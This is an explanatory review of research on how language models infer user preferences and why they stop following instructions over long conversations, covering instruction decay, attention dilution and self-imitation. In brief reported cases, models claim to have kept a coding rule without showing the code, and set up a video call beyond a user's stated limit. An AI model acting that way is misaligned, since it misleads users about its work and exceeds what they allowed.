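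Users rarely say "yes" clearly to a model's proposal, so a model can't rely on explicit acceptance alone. Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals by the assistant in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them and ignored 24%. In 41% of cases, they carried on in a way that implied acceptance, at least for the moment. Implied acceptance is a reasonable basis for continuing with a task, but a much less reasonable one for adopting a permanent rule.

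Models do better when told the status of each proposal. DeepSeek-Flash handled 6% of the pairs correctly with the raw history and 43% with a list showing which proposals the user had accepted. With reasoning on, the figures were 16% and 73%. So part of the problem is the model's failure to infer what the user has agreed to. Nobody has run this test on the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at it.

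### Which rule do the deleted sentences support?

An earlier study, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), had GPT-4 play a user who corrects drafts according to hidden preferences. These preferences varied with the source of the document, which the model being tested was never told. The main measure was how much text the user had to change over the session. This is sensible for a simulated user, but a real user may also stop editing because they have given up.

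Suppose the user has deleted several openings from the report, and all of them restated the request, as in "You asked why fewer people responded in June." Those deletions would be consistent with at least five rules about what the user prefers.

| Possible rule | What would support it over the others |
|---|---|
| Don't restate the request | The user keeps an opening that gives background |
| Put the main finding first | The user deletes openings that give background too |
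| Keep paragraphs short | The user also cuts sentences from the middle or end |
| Do this only in the report | The user keeps a similar opening in an email |
| Avoid clumsy openings | The user keeps a better-written opening that restates the request |

Ten more deletions of the same kind would be stronger evidence that the user wants something to change, but they would hardly help the model choose among the five rules, which all predict them about equally well. A different kind of paragraph would help more, such as one that begins, "The June survey went out during the school holidays." Suppose a user who only dislikes restatements would keep that sentence 90% of the time, and a user who wants the finding first would keep it 10% of the time. If the two rules were equally likely beforehand and the user keeps the sentence, the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of the first rule.

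Those invented figures are for a user who reads every sentence carefully. A hurried user might keep the sentence 95% of the time under one rule and 60% under the other, because they leave most things alone. If that user kept the sentence, the probability of the first rule would rise only from 50% to 61%. A deletion is usually better evidence than a sentence left in place, just as an explicit "yes" is better evidence than a change of subject.

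A model can learn a preference more quickly by asking about it than by waiting for a paragraph that reveals it. A good question is one whose answer the model can't already predict, such as "Should I cut only openings that repeat your request, or anything before the main finding?" If the user has already deleted ten restatements of their request, asking "Would you like me to stop restating your request?" would waste their time. Models do ask redundant questions. *Beyond expert users* (2026), which tested models as shopping assistants, found that 20% of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm preferences they had already clearly stated. No model in the study recovered more than 54% of the user's preferences.

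The user can also ask the model what rule it inferred from their edits and correct the answer. The corrected rule becomes a standing instruction, and the user can say where it applies: "Anything before the finding, but only in the report itself." Models may still miss the limit. In one case from Chen and colleagues, the user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only", but three of the four models later set up a video call with the user's editor, Priya, without asking.

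## How long does a model keep following an instruction given once?

A model doesn't have to infer an explicit instruction such as "no bullet points", but in long simulated conversations, models follow such instructions less and less often as the conversation continues. The size of this decline, called instruction decay, varies widely between tests. Compliance didn't fall in a four-turn coding test, but in a fifty-turn test with rules added along the way, the average success rate fell by about 65 percentage points.

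### Fifty turns under the same rule

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They had a model pick out rules that users had given in a collection of a million real chats from 2023. They kept rules that suited most tasks, that models did not already follow by default, and that AI judges could assess consistently. The 1,446 remaining rules include "Don't use the word 'and'", "Include rhymes" and "Present facts in bullet point form". For the user's side of the conversations, a model invented a day in the life of each of 200 fictional people and the questions that person might ask an assistant.

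The researchers tested ten open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall. Another model, GPT-oss-120B, judged each reply, counting it as a success only if it obeyed every rule in force at that turn. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell between turn 1 and turn 50.

| How the user gives the rules | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
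|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three rules at the start | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| One rule, replaced every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| One rule, with another added every ten turns, up to three | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 |

The paper reports these losses as percentages, but they are differences in percentage points between two success rates. A 26-point loss would take a model from 90% to 64%, whereas a 26% loss would leave it at about 67%. The main text also gives 63 for added rules, probably because that average includes conversations in which a new rule arrived every five turns.

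Models differed widely. With a single rule, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points, fewer than Gemini, while Gemma3-4B lost 54.5. Size does not explain the differences well, since Qwen3-4B lost 12.5 points and GPT-oss-120B, which is about thirty times larger, lost 35.5.

Most of these conversations fit within the models' context windows. Those with a single rule averaged 41,000 tokens, and most of the models have windows of 128,000 to 256,000. Some models did run out of context, and the software then dropped the oldest turns, which would have included a rule given at the start. But this cannot explain the decline in the random mix, because there the user had given every active rule within the previous 15 turns.

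### A new rule restores compliance

When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its turn-1 level, even at turn 41. So a long conversation alone does not stop a model from following a rule the user has just given.

However, accuracy often fell faster under the new rules than under the first one. When the rule was replaced every ten turns, the last rule came at turn 41. By turn 50, average accuracy was 22.7 points below its turn-1 level, nearly as large a drop as a single rule showed over the whole conversation.

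In these tests, the user told the model to forget all earlier rules and follow only the new one. Canaverde and colleagues did not test what happens when a user only repeats the same rule, but repeating it would probably work almost as well.

### Why three rules are harder than one

If a model follows each of three rules in 90% of its replies, and breaks each rule independently of the others, it will follow all three in about 73% of its replies (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The figure would be 90% if the model always broke the three rules together, and 70% if it never broke more than one at a time. A user with three rules will therefore usually see more faulty replies than a user with one, even if the model follows each rule just as often.

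With enough rules, a model is likely to break at least one, even if it rarely breaks any particular rule. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word and lists of words to include or avoid. At 80 rules, none of the models wrote an essay that followed them all. A model that independently followed each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays.

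This multiplication accounts for part of the 65-point loss in *SEQUOR*, because the models had one rule to follow at turn 1 and three at turn 50. It does not explain why models did worse with three rules given one at a time than with three given together. That difference appeared as soon as the models received the third rule, at turn 11 or 21. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones. A user who already knows that the report needs prose, British spelling and short paragraphs should probably ask for all three in one message.

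### Stated preferences and reminders

A stated preference is easier to overlook than a rule, because the user does not say what the model should do about it. If a user mentions disliking jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, the model has to connect the two itself. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called PrefEval from 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* They wrote one explicit and two implicit forms of each preference, and chose questions that a generic answer would probably get wrong. They then inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated real chats between the preference and the question.

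After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, most of the models followed an explicit preference in fewer than 10% of their answers. The researchers then added a sentence that asked the model to consider the user's earlier preference but did not restate it. The table shows the share of answers about restaurants that followed the preference.

| Model | 10 turns, no help | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no help | 300 turns, reminder |
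|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, Gemini could find and use the preference with the reminder but rarely did so without it. At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude. It still helped o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. All three models are now old, so the pattern is more useful than the scores.

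Claude 3 Sonnet also followed the first preference more often when the user mentioned other, unrelated preferences later in the conversation. The later preferences may have acted as reminders that the user's tastes mattered. The finding is consistent with the results for multiple rules in *SEQUOR*, because Zhao and colleagues scored only the first preference, while Canaverde and colleagues required the model to satisfy every rule at once.

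Multiple-choice tests make models look better at this. In PrefEval, models scored higher when they only had to choose the suitable answer from four options. In *MMPB*, another multiple-choice test, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 23 older image-reading models written descriptions of people, pets and objects that mattered to a user. Ten turns of unrelated chat lowered average accuracy only from 63.8% to 57.9%. Users do not normally supply a list of possible answers, so the free-form results are closer to ordinary use.

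Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, repeated the comparison with newer models and less direct preferences. A simulated user might try the gym in one conversation, complain about it in another and report enjoying a dance class in a third. The user's own conversations took up only about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, and unrelated chats brought the total to roughly 147,000. The researchers compared four conditions:

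- no help
- a reminder to recall the user's preference
- three worked examples of answers that used somebody's preference well
- retrieval, in which software finds the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question and repeats them next to it.

For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the reminder, the examples and retrieval improved the answers by similar amounts. The reminder added only about 35 tokens to the input, compared with about 1,200 for retrieval and 2,100 for the examples. Retrieval worked best for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and also for the two GPT-5 models when the history grew to 247,000 tokens. A reminder helps only if the model can still find the preference, which retrieval makes unnecessary because it gives the model the relevant text directly.

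The position of the preference mattered too. Guo and colleagues compared two histories of 142,000 tokens each. In one, the unrelated chats were scattered among the user's own conversations, and in the other, most came after those conversations. Both GPT-5 models did worse with the second. Together with the recovery in *SEQUOR*, this suggests that the distance from an instruction matters as well as the length of the thread.

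For the user with the report, repeating the rule itself works better than any of these reminders. "Summarize the June results, in prose" adds only two words, and the model doesn't have to find the rule earlier in the conversation. Repeating it is most worthwhile when the request lends itself to a list.

### Reminders that the model writes

Reminders can also come from the model itself. In *When Instructions Change*, Yang (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, to begin their reasoning at every turn by listing which instructions were still in force and which had lapsed. The training used about 12,900 simulated turns and rewarded both accurate lists and replies that followed them. Yang then measured how many points each model lost over the first 30 turns of *SEQUOR* conversations with three rules.

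| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5 | 3.0 |

Before training, the 32B model had the highest success rate of the three models at the first turn (73.5%) but the lowest at turn 30. How well a model follows an instruction at first is therefore a poor guide to how long it will keep following it.

These results look more encouraging than those of *StateWise*, where learning to track rules did not help models drop withdrawn ones. Yang rewarded compliant replies as well as tracking, which may explain the difference. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from writing the list and how much from rewarding the replies.

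### Two tests with code

Programmers often complain that an AI assistant drops a requirement it had already accepted. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) collected such accounts and then tested whether an unrelated request could cause an assistant to do this. Sato ran ten short conversations each with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5.

1. The model writes a small shopping-cart program.
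2. The user says that the program must store and calculate all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents.
3. The user asks for an unrelated feature that returns the three most expensive items.
4. The user asks to see the whole program.

The model kept the rule about money in all 15 conversations that Sato could judge. Of the other five, two had faulty records, in one the model never met the requirement, and in two the model ended by claiming it had kept the rule but didn't show the program. In ten further conversations, the user asked the model to reorganize the whole program at the third step, and it kept the rule in all eight that Sato could judge.

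The true loss rate could still be above zero despite the fifteen successes. If models lost the rule 18.1% of the time, the chance of seeing no losses in 15 independent trials would be 0.819¹⁵, or about 5%. Sato therefore gives 18.1% as the upper limit on the loss rate, and 31.2% for the eight conversations with reorganization. The test was also easy. It lasted four turns, involved one small file and devoted a whole message to the rule. By the last step, the code already stored money in the required way, so the model could follow the rule by copying it.

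A rule is probably harder to keep when the model has to apply it afresh each time. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, studied such a rule in 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. In most sessions, this file included an instruction to begin every new or changed function, a self-contained piece of code, with the comment "// @tracked". A program could check exactly whether the model complied. In the sessions without the file, the models wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment.

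McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule within it, the number of instruction files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect. Sonnet 4.6, the main model in the study, followed the rule in about 60% to 68% of functions regardless of file length, rule position or number of files.

Each additional function in the session lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. For example, a model that started with an 80% chance of including the comment (odds of 4 to 1) would have a 63% chance fifteen functions later (odds of 4 × 0.944¹⁵, or about 1.7 to 1).

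That average combines very different patterns. Compliance did not decline steadily when the task was to add a login system, but the odds of compliance fell by about 17% with each function when the task was to build an analytics dashboard. In the dashboard task, compliance in the files for page components fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, but it stayed high in the files for pages and layouts. McMillan had not planned to test for the decline and noticed it while analysing the data, so it needs confirmation.

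Sonnet left out the comment at least once in 756 of the 1,150 sessions that had the instruction file. In those sessions, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, but the model still included the comment 55% of the time afterwards. So one bulleted list at turn 20 doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped following the rule altogether.

Each session contained only one message from the user, so only the model's own work came between the instruction and the omissions, with no later requests or changes of subject. A model can also stop following an instruction within a single long reply, such as a draft of the whole report that starts in prose and ends in bullets.

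### What simulated users and model judges distort

*SEQUOR* used questions prepared before the conversations began, so the simulated user never reacted to a reply. If the model broke the rule at turn 12, the user simply asked the next question, and the faulty reply stayed in the conversation. A real user might object, which would remind the model of the rule. *SEQUOR* therefore probably overstates the decline for users who correct mistakes promptly.

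It may understate the decline for a user whose later requests push the model toward breaking the rule. Zhu and Yuan built such pressure into their conversations to test whether a model would give up a rule to accommodate the user. The repeated requests for more ambitious proposals in Kruthof's experiment may have created similar pressure.

The choice of rules also affects the results. Canaverde and colleagues removed rules that models tend to satisfy without being asked, which makes sense in a test of obedience but leaves only rules that go against a model's habits. "No bullet points" may well be one of these. A user who asks for correct English, which models tend to write anyway, would probably see little decay.

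PrefEval and the test by Guo and colleagues have a different weakness. They separate the preference from the question with other people's chats, which are less coherent than a long conversation about one report. In such a conversation, earlier replies in prose would also show the model what the user wanted, and the inserted chats contain no such examples.

The judges make mistakes too. Canaverde and colleagues tested GPT-oss-120B on answers that other models had written either to follow a rule or to break it. It recognized 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the answers meant to comply. Some of the answers it rejected may have broken the rule, since the researchers checked only a subset by hand. If the judge's errors were independent, a model that perfectly followed three rules would score only about 69%. A constant error rate would lower the scores at every turn and make the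 decline look slightly smaller than it was. The judge's errors could create a false decline only if it became stricter with later replies.

Guo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and its scores agreed closely with a human judge's on 100 answers. But both judges used the same scoring guide, which gave answers higher marks for awareness if they mentioned the user's preference. By the standard in *RankJudge*, a good assistant applies such a preference without announcing it, so the guide could give lower marks to the answers many users would like best.

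### Do newer models hold on longer?

There are signs that newer models follow an instruction given once more reliably. In McMillan's study, Opus 4.7 included the requested comment in about 82% of functions, compared with 55% for Opus 4.6. However, Opus 4.7 ran on a later version of Claude Code that switched on extra reasoning by default, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. Most of the recent models that Zhu and Yuan tested also rarely broke a rule, but each had only one rule to follow.

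None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in *SEQUOR*, is small and inexpensive, and the study included no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The 10.5-point loss for a single rule is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the loss with today's best models. The 40-point loss when rules accumulate is harder to dismiss, because even a model that almost never breaks a single rule will more often break at least one of several.

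## Why does an instruction weaken while it is still in the context?

An instruction not to use bullet points is still in the text the model reads at turn 60, even if the model has gone back to using them. The usual explanation is that the instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Experiments with small models support this, but it can't be the only cause, because in one experiment models did worse when the relevant text was further away, even though nothing else competed for their attention.

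### Attention dilution

The shares of attention in each head add up to 1. If a head gave every token the same share, a 50-token instruction would receive 5% of the attention in a thread of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in a thread of 100,000. The rule about bullet points is about five tokens long, so it would receive about 0.01% in a thread of 50,000.

Trained models distribute their attention less evenly. Many heads give more weight to recent text as well as to tokens that match their queries, and some give a large share of their attention to the first token, which carries little useful content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

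Giving the instruction higher attention scores delays dilution but does not prevent it. An attention head computes a score for each token, raises e to that score, and divides the result by the total for all tokens. Suppose every token of a 50-token instruction scores 5 points higher than every other token. Each instruction token then receives as much attention as e⁵, or about 148, other tokens. The instruction would receive 89% of the head's attention in a 1,000-token context but only 7% in a 100,000-token context. Its score advantage would have to grow with the conversation for it to keep the same share.

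### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this explanation in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might have to reply in French while the other had to sound joyful. To test the French-speaking copy at a given round, they replaced the other copy's latest message with a question about what a tourist does in London. A program then scored how likely the answer was to be in French.

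In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instruction less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow the instruction given to the chatbot it was talking to, although it had seen only that chatbot's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted as well.

Li and colleagues then tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The share of its attention on the system prompt barely changed while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had attended equally to every token, the share would have fallen smoothly with each new one. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own words stay close to the instruction in the model's internal representation, while the other speaker's words introduce something new.

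This pattern comes from a single attention head in 12 conversations, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that attention and compliance fell together. It fits poorly with McMillan's coding sessions, where compliance fell within a single turn, but the model in those sessions probably also read files and program output that it had not written.

### How quickly a prompt fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal state. Xiang took pairs of prompts, such as two sentences that differed by one word, and followed both with the same passage from Wikipedia. Since the later text was identical, any difference between the model's internal vectors at the same point in the passage had to come from the prompts. That difference shrank roughly as a power of t, the number of tokens since the prompt:

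difference ∝ t^(−α)

In the trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first few layers. At those values, a passage ten times as long leaves about 20% to 28% of the difference, and a passage a hundred times as long leaves 4% to 8%.

If every head attended uniformly and the prompt could affect later tokens only through direct attention, α would approach 1, and a passage ten times as long would leave 10% of the difference. But later tokens can also get information about the prompt indirectly, from a token just after the prompt that has already picked it up. Xiang calls this relay. In an untrained network, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the difference that remained late in the passage, depending on the layer. Training weakens relay, and the prompt's influence fades faster in trained models than in untrained ones, where α was only about 0.2 to 0.5.

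The size of the difference between the prompts hardly affected how fast its effect faded. In the last layer measured in Pythia-160m, a small open model, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed by one word. The unrelated sentences had a larger effect at first, but it shrank in the same proportion. The kind of difference did matter in trained models, where the effect of a paraphrase faded more slowly (α = 0.59). By this measure, writing "NEVER use bullet points" might strengthen the rule's effect at first without making it fade more slowly.

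To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens as the passage grew, just enough to offset the shrinking share they would get under uniform attention. This lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25 in the same layer of Pythia-160m. An equally strong boost to a stretch of the Wikipedia text lowered it only to 0.53, which is good evidence that dilution is a cause of the fading in this model.

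The models were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and for these measurements Xiang used versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. The passages were no longer than about 2,000 tokens and were unrelated to the prompts, so little in them would direct the models' attention back to the prompts, whereas a request to summarize the June results might direct it back to a rule about formatting. The internal difference also doesn't measure compliance, since a small remaining effect could still be enough to make a model start a paragraph instead of a list.

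### A theorem about very long texts

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference in a model's final layer:

difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

Here P is the length of the longer prompt in tokens, L is the number of layers, and C is a constant that depends on the model. Because t eventually outgrows any fixed power of its logarithm, the limit approaches 0 as the text gets longer. Two prompts followed by the same text would then lead to almost the same probabilities for the next token.

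The theorem covers transformers that rescale their vectors before each main operation and use standard attention over all the earlier text. It does not cover models whose layers attend only to recent text. The theorem requires attention scores to stay within fixed bounds, so an instruction's score advantage cannot keep growing to offset the dilution. The rescaling guarantees these bounds. The theorem also requires that the vectors not shrink towards zero before rescaling, because rescaling could then turn tiny differences into large ones. Xiang checked this second condition on the texts in the study but did not prove it for every text.

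Xiang warns that the limit is "uninformative" at the lengths in the experiments. It starts to constrain the model only when the text is much longer than the prompt's length multiplied by the ratio between a head's largest and smallest attention weights. In the early layers of the trained Pythia-160m, that ratio was typically more than 10 million. For a 50-token instruction, the text would therefore have to be far longer than 500 million tokens, or 500 times a million-token context window. The theorem shows that a prompt must eventually lose its direct influence, but not whether this happens by turn 60.

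### What survives in the text

An instruction can keep affecting a model's output after its direct influence fades if the text it has already shaped continues to reflect it. Xiang let two small models write freely after different prompts, then used a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a few generated tokens. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre in the prompt. It could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing.

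The prompt's language persisted in the output because each new token followed text already in that language. The internal trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as the trace of a single changed word. This persistence is fragile, since between 4 and 11 of every 32 Qwen texts switched language at some point.

The rule against bullet points could survive in the same way. After 59 replies in prose, the model has plenty of evidence that the next one should be in prose too, even if the rule now has little effect. A preference that rarely affects the text doesn't have this support. If the user asks at turn 2 for dates in a particular format and no date comes up until turn 50, the model has only the original request to go on. Copying earlier replies also preserves mistakes, so a few lists earlier in the conversation could lead to more, despite the rule.

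### Position and length

In the fifty-turn test by Canaverde and colleagues, a new rule restored compliance even at turn 41. Uniform attention can't explain this, because it would give the new rule as small a share of attention as an equally long rule from turn 1, so position must matter too.

The best-known evidence on position is *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues. According to *Prompt Design at Scale*, it covered six model families and found that models retrieved information best from the beginning or end of a long text and worst from the middle. In 2025, Hong and colleagues tested 18 commercial models and found none that retrieved information reliably across its whole advertised context window. By the 2023 pattern, a model at turn 60 would retrieve a rule from turn 1 more reliably than one from turn 25. But both studies tested retrieval, and a model can retrieve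 a rule without following it.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of length, position and distracting text. They split short problems into the question and the evidence needed to answer it, then inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. At that length, Llama-3.1-8B could copy out the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

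They then replaced the essays with blank spaces and put all the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B, even though only the total length had changed and the distance between evidence and question had not.

In another version, the blank or unrelated tokens stayed in the context, but the models could not attend to them. Llama's accuracy on the multiple-choice problems fell from 62.8% with no extra tokens to 41.7% with 30,000. Dilution can't explain this drop, because the hidden tokens took no share of attention and only moved the evidence further from the question. Du and colleagues link the drop to a positional bias that models acquire in training.

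Larger commercial models' scores fell less, or rose, when Du and colleagues put 30,000 blank tokens between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on maths problems and 1 point on the multiple-choice problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on maths. The results for Claude are hard to use because the paper prints the same figures for two tasks.

Two papers from 2026 found different effects of context length. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compares how much a piece of evidence helps within a long text with how much it helps on its own. For Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell from 0.999 at 4,000 tokens to 0.163 at 32,000, and the two other models tested also declined sharply. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-235B predicted a program's output slightly better with 30,000 tokens of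 code than with 10,000, while DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse. The longer versions were more likely to include code that the model needed, which may have hidden some of the harm from length.

Long conversations can also be hard for reasons other than their length. *ProgramDistill* (2026) gave nine models coding tasks in which later repairs depended on earlier ones. Scores fell as the number of dependent repairs increased, even among runs with contexts of similar length. A request at turn 60 often depends on more earlier decisions than one at turn 5, so some apparent forgetting may occur because the later task is harder.

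Models may also do less work when the context is long. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four flagship models on long research tasks. The models gave up, or offered uncertain wrong answers, long before their context windows were full. Methods that shortened the context helped mainly because the models kept searching.

Length alone clearly harmed the small models that Du and colleagues tested. Its effect on the strongest models of late 2026 is much less certain, because the most careful experiments used older models.

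### Giving the instruction more attention

If an instruction fades because it receives too little attention, a developer can increase that attention directly. Li and colleagues proposed a method called split-softmax, which raises the instruction's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%, and the method scales down the shares of all other tokens to keep the total at 100%.

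Split-softmax kept LLaMA2-chat-70B closer to its instructions, but stronger settings lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages lowered the score similarly and used more of the context window. When both methods were set to lower the MMLU score by about the same amount, split-softmax worked better early in a 16-turn conversation and repetition worked better later.

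Xiang applied an attention boost to small instruction-tuned models. Told to "answer only in French", Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 31% of its 2,048-token outputs entirely in French without the boost and 94% with it. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the boost also made the 1.5B model talk about the instruction itself more often. It did so in the second half of 19% of outputs without the boost and between 56% and 69% with it. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

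The side effect was milder in eight-turn conversations, where it appeared mainly in the first reply. The share of conversations that stayed in French throughout rose from 78% to 84% with a weak boost and to 91% with a stronger one. Xiang treats these gains as trends because each setting had only 32 conversations. A constant boost did about as well as one that grew with the text, so the extra attention seems to matter more than an exact correction for length.

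Such a boost could easily backfire for the user with the report. The model might follow the instruction to avoid bullets but annoy the user by mentioning their formatting rules in the reply.

### Steering at every token

Another approach changes the model's internal state directly. *DIAL* (2026) builds on classifier-free guidance, which runs the model twice for each token, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The second run adds a lot of computation, so DIAL trains a small add-on to imitate the result in a single run. The add-on keeps its own copy of the instruction and can adjust the model's internal vector at every token, so the instruction does not have to compete with the rest of the conversation for attention.

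The researchers tested DIAL on Gemma-2-9B in ten-turn conversations where every reply was supposed to express a concept. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept. When the model received the concept only in the first prompt, its score fell from 1.44 at turn 1 to 0.64 at turn 2. With DIAL instead of the prompt, the score fell from 1.55 to 1.13. The table shows the scores at turn 10.

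| Method | Concept score at turn 10 |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.16 |
| Prompt in the first turn only | 0.20 |
| DIAL steering | 0.69 |
| Prompt repeated in every turn | 1.27 |
| Prompt repeated in every turn, with DIAL | 1.62 |

Repeating the prompt worked much better than steering alone. Dilution may not be the only cause of the steep fall after a single turn, since a model could reasonably interpret a request in the first message as applying only to the first answer. Repeating the instruction removes that ambiguity and also puts the instruction closer to the new request.

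DIAL declined partly because it was trained only on single-turn replies. When the researchers added unrelated earlier turns to half of the training examples, the steered model's overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. The original version's score had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10. Training with the added turns took 12 hours on one high-end chip, compared with about 4 hours for the original.

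Steering barely slows the model down. In *DIAL*, the steered model kept 96% to 99% of its normal output speed. But strong settings can make replies less coherent, and steering does badly with some precise rules. Steering alone succeeded only about 10% of the time when the model had to put an exact word at an exact position. It also requires access to the model's internal state, which users of commercial chat apps don't have.

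### Restating the rule or starting again

The user can restate the rule without special access. If attention is uniform across a 50,000-token thread, a second copy of a short rule adds almost nothing to the rule's share, so most of the benefit probably comes from placing the rule near the request. The main drawback is that the user has to remember to restate it.

Du and colleagues tested a more thorough remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then gave it only that evidence and the question in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, Mistral-7B's accuracy on maths problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a separate test of questions about long documents. The method works only if the model copies out all the evidence the question requires.

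The user with the report could do something similar by asking the model to list the definitions and rules now in force, correcting the list, and pasting it into a new chat with the current draft. This would restore the definition of "wave one" and the rule about bullet points. It would probably lose the preference about opening sentences unless the user added it, because the user showed that preference only through edits and never stated it.

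### Does the decline level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that models do not keep drifting further from their instructions as a conversation continues. At each turn, they measured how far three open models' probabilities for the next words diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the standard for good behaviour. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style. In another, they played shop or airline customers with fixed goals.

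The divergence moved up and down but showed no steady rise over about eight to ten turns. To estimate the level at which it settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall and a low one tends to rise. The expected change is zero when the divergence equals −a/b, which is about 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B (a = 29.2, b = −1.43).

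Reminders of the goal had modest effects. In the customer conversations, they lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an AI judge's scores by 16% to 27%. They also lowered the estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but for Llama-3.1-70B it rose from 14.8 to 15.7. Dongre and colleagues nevertheless describe the shift as consistently downward.

A negative b is weak evidence that something pulls the model back towards its goal, because random fluctuation around a fixed level of divergence would also give a b of about −1. For Llama-3.1-70B, b was −1.05. Fluctuations of that size could also make a slow rise in divergence hard to detect over so few turns. And two models can word a reply differently while both follow the rule, so divergence from GPT-4.1 doesn't necessarily mean that the model disobeyed.

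Xiang's results suggest that a decline can seem to have stopped when it has only slowed. If α is 0.6, the prompt loses about a third of its remaining effect between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens after it, but only about 1.5% between 40,000 and 41,000. An eight-turn test could easily miss such a slow decline, whereas the fifty-turn conversations in *SEQUOR* were long enough for the losses to add up.

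## What happens when the model copies its own replies or loses earlier text?

Suppose the user with the report has asked for no bullet points, but at turn 40 the model replies with a bulleted list and the user is too busy to object. At turn 41 the context still contains the rule, but it also contains a reply that breaks it, much closer to the new request. Models tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier replies, which is known as self-imitation. The same ability that lets a model learn from a user's examples can also lead it to repeat its own mistakes.

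A conversation can also lose earlier text when it outgrows the model's context window. If a user asked for no lists and the model later used them anyway, the request is older than the replies that break it, so it may disappear first while the lists remain.

### An instruction against fifty contrary replies

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how many bad examples it takes to override an instruction. They told 13 models to respond to every question in a certain way, such as translating it into Russian. They wrote the model's first 1 to 50 replies themselves, and made all of them do something else, such as translate the question into French. They then asked a new question and checked whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern.

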